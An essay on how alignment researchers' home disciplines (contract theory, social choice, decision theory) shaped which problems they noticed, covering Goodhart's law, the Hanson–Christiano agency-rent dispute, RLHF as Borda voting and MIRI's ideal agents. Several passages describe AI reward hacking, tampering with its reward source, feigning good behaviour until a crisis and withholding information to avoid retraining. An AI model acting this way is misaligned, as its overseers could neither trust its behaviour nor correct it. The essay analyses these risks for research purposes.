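# How researchers' home disciplines shaped which AI alignment problems they noticed

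## How a field's methods can select its problems

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do, and to aim at, what people intend. It is difficult because developers choose only a measure of success, usually a score or a set of examples, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well by that measure. Nobody writes out the rules that the system follows. If a company trains an assistant on its customers' ratings, for example, honest answers and flattery both earn good ratings, and the company cannot tell from the ratings alone which habit the assistant has picked up. This is a nuisance in a chatbot but could be a disaster in a system that runs a power grid or writes its own successor. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of such systems altogether.

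AI alignment is a young field, and many of its researchers trained in something else. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field grew apart from universities, traces modern alignment research to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later brought the subject to academic audiences. Others brought methods developed for different problems, and five groups matter here. Economists start from the principal-agent problem, which is how to get someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot see all they know or do. Decision theorists study an ideal agent with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, who always picks the action with the best expected result. Reinforcement learning researchers write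 a reward function, which scores a program's behaviour, and build programs that learn by trial and error to raise that score. Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. Interpretability researchers treat a trained network as a mechanism and try to explain its behaviour through its internal computations.

Here, "toolkit" means the models, formal objects, standard examples and standards of proof that a researcher brings from a home discipline. Standards of proof are the easiest of these to overlook. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that most AI research reports average performance, so a 99.9% success rate looks excellent, whereas a safety claim depends on the other 0.1%. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found four that reported worst-case or adversarial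 results and none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was small and had only one coder, but the result suggests that people carried the habits of mainstream machine learning into alignment. Navaie's own definition of alignment requires good behaviour under "worst-case, adversarial" conditions, wording that a security engineer would use but an economist probably wouldn't.

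The hypothesis is that researchers notice early the problems their field's methods can express, and notice late, or never, the problems that lie in something those methods take as given. In the extreme case, a problem falls between fields, and no group could state it in its standard model because each took part of it as given. If the hypothesis holds, a generalist (a researcher trained in, or publishing in, two or more of these disciplines) should notice more problems than a specialist.

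### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan gave the idea its best-known form in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964) with his law of the instrument, that a small boy with a hammer will find that everything needs pounding. He also made a narrower and more useful remark about scientists, that they tend to formulate a problem so that solving it requires the techniques they are already good at. On this account, scientists still see the problem but reformulate it to suit their methods.

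Fifty years earlier the economist Thorstein Veblen had described the worse failure of not seeing the problem at all. Wais's *Trained Incapacity* traces the phrase in its title to a book Veblen published in 1914. Veblen was writing about business people, who were so used to judging everything by money that they could not appreciate what industry as a whole required. The critic Kenneth Burke later defined trained incapacity as a state of affairs in which "one's very abilities can function as blindnesses". His example was chickens that have learned to come to a bell for food and keep coming when the bell means punishment. In *The Expert and Educated Incapacity*, Herman Kahn, who founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, applied the idea to experts whose training keeps them from even perceiving a problem. Kahn did not object to the training. He thought that society needs the skills and that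 a narrower view comes with them.

Veblen himself wrote, though, that the trouble might come less from incapacity than from a "conventionally righteous disregard" of anything but money. Perhaps the business people saw the wider problem and did not think it was their concern. The same could be true of any group of AI researchers said to have been blind to something.

In the 1930s, the Polish microbiologist Ludwik Fleck asked this question about groups rather than individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, a thought collective is a community of people who exchange ideas, and its thought style is a shared readiness for "identically directed perception, evaluation and use of what is perceived". For Fleck, one mark of a thought style is that the problems that interest the collective have features in common. Something that one collective treats as a fact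 may not exist for another. Most people belong to several collectives, but usually to distant ones, such as a laboratory, a church and a climbing club, so the styles do not conflict within one person. A generalist in AI is more likely to face such a conflict, because the collectives are closely related and disagree about the same machines.

The later idea of undone science leaves out the psychology. *Symposium*, a discussion of risk and ignorance in reproductive medicine, quotes the usual definition of undone science as research that is "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" but that social movements or civil society organisations often identify as worth doing. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, on citizens' groups and technology, credits the term to the sociologist Scott Frickel and his collaborators and gives the example of rare diseases, which medical researchers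 long neglected until patients' associations drew attention to them. In this account somebody does see the gap, but the people who could fill it see no profit in it or find it too expensive.

### How separate the research communities are

If researchers from different backgrounds always worked together, each could make up for what the others missed, but disciplinary boundaries get in the way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that these boundaries shape what researchers read, whom they work with and which standards they apply to evidence. Researchers can try to measure how strong the boundaries are.

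The largest measurement concerns a neighbouring divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers work mostly on keeping advanced systems under control, while ethics researchers work mostly on bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often the two groups write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 216 hand-picked keywords, and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed authors as safety or ethics if their papers matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed otherwise. Their co-authorship network covers the 4,564 authors with two or more papers.

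Homophily, in this study, is the share of co-authorship ties that join two people with the same label, and it came to 83.1%. With two groups of similar size, choosing co-authors at random would give roughly half, so the preference for one's own side is real. But 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, and it is not clear how the calculation treats them. The overall figure and the separate ones for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) are exactly consistent if every tie counted has a safety or an ethics author at each end. So the mixed authors seem either to be left out or to be assigned to whichever side they lean towards. The 83.1% figure does not mean that hardly anyone crosses over, because about half of the people who publish repeatedly had matched keywords from both lists.

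Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the two sides depends on a few brokers, well-connected authors who lie on the shortest chains of co-authorship from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of those chains, and the top 5% on 88.1%. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random over the same network, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%, so most of the concentration comes from the general pattern of co-authorship, in which a few people write with many others. The two sides are not especially far apart either. Within five steps along the network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics.

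The study cannot show how far apart economists, decision theorists, reinforcement learning researchers, security engineers and interpretability researchers are. Its keyword list puts reward hacking, prompt injection and mechanistic interpretability all under safety, so a paper written jointly by reinforcement learning, security and interpretability researchers would count as collaboration within safety. The instructions for the language model excluded work on traditional cybersecurity, and the sample did not include economics or philosophy journals. Researchers also read and cite many authors with whom they never write a paper.

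In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the topics of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. As expected, the ethics papers concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers on anticipating what more capable systems might do. Both groups also shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This counts against a strict version of the hypothesis, since two communities with different methods had arrived at some of the same problems. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that when the two sides merely coexist, issues at the intersection can be overlooked, and one side can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them.

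### Other reasons for missing a problem

If a group did miss something, its training is only one possible reason. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton offer another in their research on the AI safety community. In a project announced by the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, they studied how the community produces knowledge, examining web forums, career advising, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its foundations include effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly to what people should do now.

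Ahmed and her colleagues open with the example of a computer science undergraduate who joins a student club, reads *Superintelligence*, moves on to the forums and ends up building language models at a company. The student gets the job through their training but learns which problems to work on from the club and the forums. If that is typical, home disciplines matter less than the hypothesis says. However, they did not compare this community with others in depth, so their work does not settle whether an economist who joins it goes on thinking like an economist.

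Funding is the most obvious rival explanation for which problems researchers choose. Coefficient Giving, a funder with ties to effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability partly to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes a broader charge by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If funding is the main influence, topics should rise and fall with the grants, whatever the researchers studied at university.

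If access to models, rather than a field's methods, determined which problems researchers noticed, people inside the companies should notice new failures first, whatever their background, and theorists who need no model should be unaffected. Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors. By 2025, a frontier model took more than 100,000. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best systems, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. Company review makes this explanation harder to test, because a problem can be noticed but never published. A former OpenAI employee said the review process affects which projects people will even take on.

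Timing may affect which problems researchers notice, too. Some failures could not be observed until systems capable of them existed, so every group should notice those at about the same time. Researchers' forecasts also affect which problems they choose, since someone who thinks human-level AI is two years away will not choose a problem that needs six years of work.

Social ties are harder to separate from the other influences, and people disagree about whether they do harm. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Transformer argues that this invites groupthink, and quotes critics who compare research on "scheming" AI with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which eager researchers read too much into what they saw. Academic language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. Defenders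 mostly cite the need for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere, and conference review takes at least that long. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. This is a good reason to publish quickly but a poor reason not to read existing work, since reinventing a method wastes the time a hurried researcher is trying to save. Programmes that recruit from other disciplines may loosen the social ties, but for now researchers' shared blind spots could come from their friendships as easily as from their methods.

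Self-selection is the rival I would find hardest to exclude.

Researchers may choose methods that suit what they already believe. Someone who expects AI systems to be ordinary tools, for example, has little reason to study a theory of ideal agents.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence on this. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. A third of them had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence (the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their main goal). Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives this as the share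 who "had heard of" it, which overstates their ignorance. The safety researchers in the sample knew less than the others about standard machine learning concepts, but there were only about ten of them.

Respondents who were familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI. Among those who knew scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at 0.23, and it doesn't show which led to the other. Learning the concept may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn it. Many respondents also seem to have had the idea without knowing the term, since 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field also gave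 each participant one of four short texts to read, and opinions barely changed. We would expect this result from self-selection, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test of the effects of years of training.

Better evidence would come from several groups that studied the same problem in the same years with similar access to AI models. If their results differ according to the formal models they used, disciplinary training is the likelier cause. Biographies can also reveal self-selection, as when a researcher worried about a problem before learning the method that expresses it. Published formal models help most because readers can examine their assumptions. A grant can explain why an economist studies AI, but it does not easily explain why the economist's equations leave out a particular factor.

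The same four questions therefore apply to each case. What can the group's methods represent? What do they take as given? What did the group notice, and when? Who first stated what it missed? The last question is needed to test the hypothesis, because anyone can list what a discipline overlooked with hindsight. An omission counts as a blind spot only if someone else, with no better access to the systems, could already see the problem.

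## Economists: contracts and incentives

Economists were studying the principal-agent problem, which closely resembles the alignment problem, long before anyone worked on AI safety. An employer (the principal) can't see everything a worker (the agent) does, so pay has to depend on something measurable, and that measure never exactly matches what the employer wants.

### Measures and targets

Two papers from 1975 describe the difficulty. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, collected examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications. When an orphanage's budget depends on the number of children in it, the director has a reason to make adoption difficult. In the other paper, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government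 tries to use it for control. He was writing about British attempts to steer the economy through the money supply. His remark became Goodhart's law, which most people know in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed how an employer should pay an agent who divides effort between two tasks when only one can be measured. Suppose a teacher on a flat salary will do a certain amount of work and does not mind how the hours split between test preparation and creative problem-solving. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, the teacher will spend every hour on test preparation, because it is equally tiring and pays more. If the school cannot do without creative problem-solving, the best bonus is therefore zero, even though test scores are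 easy to measure. Real teachers care about their pupils and would not go that far, but a larger bonus still shifts their time toward test preparation.

A reward function raises almost exactly this problem. Economists had a formal account of it 25 years before AI researchers began cataloguing reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designer did not intend.

### Incomplete contracts

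*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield, explicitly compares reward functions to contracts. They begin with the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. It would align agent and principal perfectly, but nobody can write one. A reward function is an attempt at the same thing, because it assigns a value to every combination of state and action, and they argue that it falls short for much the same reasons.

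People who draft contracts cannot think of every contingency, and neither can people who design rewards. Drafting a contract takes time and money, as does engineering a reward. A contract cannot depend on facts that no court could verify, just as a reward cannot depend on something that no known technique can teach a system to recognise. Parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more, much as designers plan to revise a reward after watching the system run. The parallel is weakest where one party keeps quiet about a gap to protect an advantage, since designers do not bargain with their software. Even so, a powerful system that expected people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the old one.

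Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should look for the best incomplete reward. Some of their advice comes directly from Holmström and Milgrom. It is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. A strong reward for arriving quickly will make the car less likely to make room for them, so the best reward may be weaker than engineers could make it.

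Other advice comes from the theory of property rights. If a contract cannot cover everything, it can be better to sell the firm to the agent, because an owner who keeps all the profits has a reason to consider everything that affects them. By analogy, a social network could reward its photo-tagging system for advertising revenue, staff retention and the absence of bad publicity as well as for correct tags. When Google's software labelled black people as gorillas, it probably did damage on all these counts. But profit is also a proxy, and although it is a broader measure, a sufficiently capable system could exploit it too.

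Their central argument is that human contracts rely on unwritten terms, which a robot's reward lacks. Suppose a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk around it, knowing that a court would read the contract as forbidding breakage, that the boss might deduct the cost from their pay or fire them, that other employers might hear about it, and that they would feel guilty. Courts and customs supply the unwritten terms, and the worker can reason about them in advance.

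In their view, programming a community's norms into the robot would not solve this, because it is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, the vase does not matter, unless it is sacred to the patients. They conjecture that an aligned system will need to be able to consult outside norms, as the worker does. Economists were themselves slow to appreciate the role of these norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield credit legal scholars, from the 1960s onwards, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter with pressing economists to recognise it.

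Researchers have since applied the same ideas to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on both the economic theory and the law of agency. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider teams in which one AI delegates work to others. Each subordinate sees things that the supervisor does not, which is a problem if their goals differ. Rauba and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments on AI deception as evidence that the goals do differ. They need this outside evidence because a principal-agent model takes the agent's preferences as given and does not explain how training produced them.

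### The dispute between Hanson and Christiano

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop training AI on human feedback, published *What failure looks like*. He wanted to replace the image of a malicious machine suddenly seizing power with something more realistic, and he described two ways things could go wrong.

One is Goodhart's law on the scale of a whole society. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that raise the measure. In this scenario, companies pursue profit, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces make people feel safe, partly by hiding their failures. People notice and correct the measures for a while, but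 the system eventually becomes too complicated for them to fix. Christiano thought people would really be getting richer for much of this time, which would make it hard to agree that anything was wrong. Later writers on gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human work, took up a similar worry.

Christiano's other scenario concerns systems that seek influence for their own ends. Developers keep whatever scores well in training, and a system seeking influence would score well because that is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour may only select systems that are good at appearing well behaved. Such systems would be useful and harmless until a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack gave them more to gain by defecting, and then many could fail at once. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it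 very plausible that it would by default.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already told Yudkowsky that a sudden AI takeover did not fit what economists know about growth. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he argued that the scenario Christiano feared conflicted with what economists know about agents. Hanson read it as a prediction of enormous agency rents, which are what agents gain beyond normal pay because their principals cannot observe everything.

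The example of a gold mine, which Rauba and colleagues also use, shows where such rents come from. Suppose hard work costs a miner $10 in effort and raises the chance of finding gold from one in three to two in three. The owner sees only whether there is gold, and cannot fine the miner for failing. Hard work adds one-third to the probability of a bonus, so the bonus must be at least $30 to make up for the $10 of effort. With a $30 bonus, a hard-working miner earns $20 on average, and the agency rent is the $10 left after subtracting the cost of effort. If a find is worth $1,500 to the owner, hard work brings in an extra $500 on average, so the owner still profits greatly. This calculation already assumes that the miner reasons perfectly, so being cleverer would not raise the rent, which depends on the cost of effort and on how much the outcome reveals about it.

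Hanson argued roughly that economists usually assume perfectly rational, "and thus infinitely smart", agents, and typically find that the rents these agents earn are limited and modest. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, unusual agents and agents who can easily coordinate, but greater intelligence is not among them. Hanson expected losses from delegation to grow in proportion to what people delegate, so people would lose more with better AI but gain enough to come out ahead. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why.

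Christiano replied that he had not predicted unusual rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems rich, as trade has enriched China without impoverishing Americans. People would be worse off only relative to the machines, unless the two came into conflict. But people care about their share of influence over the future, and that share would shrink. In September 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that this had left him "kind of baffled", since he had thought agency failure was the whole point. He could not see why AI should redistribute more wealth, or do so more suddenly, than other large changes, if that was Christiano's worry. Hanson's reading was understandable, because Christiano had himself compared the early stages of his scenario to principal-agent problems in human institutions.

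Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then put the question to both men and several economists. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), they accept that Christiano's scenario is consistent with ordinary rents, because the damage happens outside the contract. If a worker saves their wages, buys a gun and later shoots the employer, economists do not count the shooting as an agency rent. Principal-agent theory might help estimate how much an AI could earn, but it does not cover what the AI does with the money.

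Their more damaging finding is that most principal-agent models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. The models therefore leave out the older fear, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, of an AI that pursues its goal in a way nobody foresaw. The owner of the gold mine cannot see whether the miner works, but knows that working and shirking are the only options. Suppose the miner can also scatter gold dust in an empty mine for $1. The miner then collects the $30 bonus for certain and keeps $29, compared with $10 from honest work. An owner who knew about this trick would write a different contract, but one who had never thought of it would offer the same bonus and pay it for a worthless mine.

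Carlier and Davidson asked Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist, about an AI that meets a climate target through a chemical reaction that nobody had considered. Garrett said the case would be easy to model, and that a principal unaware of the reaction "could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". He thought economists may have seen little point in studying it because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption. He also cautioned against taking the literature to mean that such things cannot happen. So an economist could model the problem, at least once someone had asked about it.

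The models also leave out any advantage in intelligence that the agent might have over the principal. Hanson's infinitely smart agents usually face infinitely smart principals. Carlier and Davidson say they searched extensively and talked to several contract theorists, but they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. A reader complained that they had not explained how they searched, so others may exist. Hanson had said that he knew of such models and that they showed no huge extra rents. When someone asked for references, he gave search links and three papers, but the questioner reported that these limited the agent's rationality, or both sides' equally. Takuro Yamashita, an economist Carlier and Davidson consulted, said that economists could model a less rational principal but mostly had not, "just because of the nature of the questions that have been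 asked". Those questions usually concerned companies and their customers or staff, where the company is the more sophisticated side.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never claimed strong evidence against high rents, only that the burden of argument lay with those who expected them. He added that people can call any theory brittle and limited, and that critics of economics do so constantly. He also argued that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had every reason to add unawareness to their models if models without it explained real agency problems badly. He did not consider it an objection that a conclusion follows easily from its assumptions, since the same is true of supply and demand.

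This is a good defence of the models as accounts of ordinary employment. It works for AI only if people's ignorance of what an AI might do resembles an employer's ignorance of what an employee might do. In the discussion, Carlier and Davidson's side conceded that the Bostrom and Yudkowsky scenario departs from human experience and that this counts against it, but pointed out that the departure follows naturally from a sudden, massive gap in intelligence. The disagreement is about whether such a gap will appear, which agency theory cannot settle.

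Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, challenged a different assumption, that someone will enforce the contract. He answered the example of the child monarch with Edward V of England, whose protector took the throne as Richard III. This single case is weak evidence, because advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too, and a useful comparison would show whether they overthrow child rulers at a higher rate. But Hanson's economists mostly study agents under working courts, and an AI powerful enough to ignore the courts would fall outside their models.

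Both omissions count under the test in the previous section. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described unforeseen, catastrophic actions years before this dispute, and they needed no special access to AI systems to do so. It is harder to say that Hanson was blind to the problem, because he had been arguing with Yudkowsky about AI risk for more than a decade. He knew the scenario and thought it improbable, and the models he relied on gave him no reason to change his mind.

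### Contracts for agents with unknown options

At least one economist had already dropped the assumption that the principal knows all the actions available to the agent. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considered a principal who knows some of these actions but suspects there are others, and who judges each contract by its worst possible result. He proved that the best contract is usually linear, which means the agent gets a fixed share of the output.

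The guarantee holds because sharing the output ties the agent's gain to the principal's. Suppose the agent receives a quarter of the output and has at least one known action that would leave them with an expected $1,500 after costs. They will choose another action only if it leaves them with at least as much. A quarter of the expected output must then be at least $1,500, so the expected output is at least $6,000, and the principal's three quarters come to at least $4,500. The principal doesn't need to know anything about the agent's other actions.

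The argument fails if an action can destroy more than it produces. Carroll's model allows for actions that the principal could not imagine, but it rules out disastrous ones by assuming that output never falls below zero. It also assumes limited liability, so the agent never has to pay the principal. Suppose output could be negative, and the agent discovers a gamble with an even chance of producing $40,000 or losing $1 million. The agent would get a quarter of the gain and bear none of the loss, so it expects $5,000 and prefers the gamble to the known action. The principal expects to lose $485,000.

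The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, treats this gap as a research question in its agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. AISI notes that Carroll's result excludes actions such as corporate sabotage, which nobody should rule out for an AI. It asks which contract is best when the principal must accept a less useful system to lower the chance of harm. It also wants models in which both sides have limited reasoning ability but the principal's is much weaker, a case that Carlier and Davidson could hardly find. Its suggested example, a proof system in which the prover has more computing power than the verifier, comes from theoretical computer science rather than economics.

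AISI's researchers also point out that in most economic models of communication, the party giving information has fixed preferences, whereas developers can change an AI's preferences by training it in response to what it does. An AI that knew this might behave differently to avoid being changed.

### Raters who disagree

Economists also had a theory of something that machine learning researchers mostly treated as noise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind most chatbots, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score, to these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

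P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods assume a single true reward that people's preferences reflect "up to noise". If 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B, these methods treat A as slightly better and the minority's choices as mistakes. But the minority may want something else, in which case fitting the model amounts to holding an election under a voting rule that nobody chose.

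Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that with unlimited data, a flexible enough model and pairs of answers drawn evenly, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count. In this voting method, with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. If 60 of 100 raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40 rank B over C over A, B wins with 140 points to A's 120, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B.

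| Answer | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Borda score | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

B wins even though a majority prefers A to B. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted chance of winning must equal the average share of comparisons it actually wins. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the last column. Fitting the formula to these raters gives B a score about 0.3 above A's, which implies that 58% of people would choose B over A, when 40% do.

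B may be a reasonable choice, since everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% put A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, at the risk of blandness. But the outcome depends on details that developers rarely think of as political. If they remove C, which nobody ranks first, A wins by 60 to 40. A also wins if they keep C but record only the majority's choice for each pair, as many developers do. Halpern and colleagues identify that procedure as a different voting method, the Copeland rule. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, the scores become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A wins.

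No other voting rule avoids all such difficulties. In the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, it makes one person a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three respectable voting methods each pick a different winner.

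Neither Borda nor a simple majority measures how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but a poorer student may miss the chance to go to college as a result. Averaging everyone's benefit would favour mentioning the grant, but that average cannot, in general, be calculated from comparisons alone.

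They also tested the effect on real data from a public dataset, in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A reward model trained on the pooled judgments scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments did so on 4%, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues then built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, and used the low end of the range to penalise answers that divide opinion. The better version cut the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

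The concept behind this discovery came from economics, but computer scientists who had learned it brought it to alignment. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who made the discovery, are computer scientists. One of them, Hadfield-Menell, had already called the aggregation of preferences an alignment problem in the 2018 paper on contracts he wrote with Hadfield. The mathematics was not new. Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity back through several independent rediscoveries to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, although the early authors assumed that a single set of scores had generated the comparisons. Computer scientists had held regular workshops on voting theory since 2006, but Conitzer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that little work connected voting theory to the alignment of modern AI.

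### Do economists expect something different from AI?

If training shapes what people believe about AI as well as which problems they study, economists' forecasts should differ from other groups'. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts from 69 academic economists, 52 AI company staff and AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts across many subjects. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, which also gives the sample sizes.

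The groups gave similar answers. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, a small fall in the share of people in the labour force, and American economic growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above official forecasts. On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%, AI experts at 62%, the public at 59% and superforecasters at 55%. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each one. The experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon such AI would arrive.

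Only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Their training may well explain this difference, since economists have long-standing views on job guarantees that are unrelated to AI.

The survey therefore counts against the idea that economists are unusually sceptical about AI. It is a weaker test of whether their methods lead them to overlook particular problems. Many of the economists already worked on AI or technological change, so they may have been more interested in the subject than other economists. Karger and colleagues also described the possible futures themselves and asked for numbers, so the economists did not have to think of dangers that the questions left out.

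## Decision theorists: ideal rational agents

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky founded, started with an imagined machine that has unlimited computing power, reasons without error and knows exactly what it is trying to achieve, whereas economists' models of delegation start with an employer and a worker. The researchers did not expect anyone to build such a machine, but they thought that people who could not describe a safe agent even under these conditions were not ready to build one under worse ones.

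### Why MIRI started from an ideal agent

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explained the choice with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could run it, so practical chess programs take shortcuts, but their designers know from Shannon's work what the shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence before anyone built a machine smarter than people, because testing would not reveal what such a machine might do in situations its designers had never imagined.

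In 2015, MIRI explained that it chose problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the task were much easier. For example, researchers with a computer the size of Jupiter and the sole goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible still could not write the program. The program would need a model of the world in which it could find carbon atoms and the bonds between them, and it would have to keep finding them after learning that atoms consist of smaller things.

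Maximising a score is easier, at least in principle. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It drops the programs that get the observations wrong and gives each of the others a weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But MIRI pointed out that this method works as intended only if the agent cannot tamper with the box that issues the rewards. If it can, its best plan is very likely to be opening the box and fixing the score at its maximum. MIRI's researchers worked this out from the definition of the agent, without running an experiment.

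Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, "absolutely crucial" for very reliable programs, but they left it out of the agenda because plenty of people were already working on it.

### Agents inside the world they model

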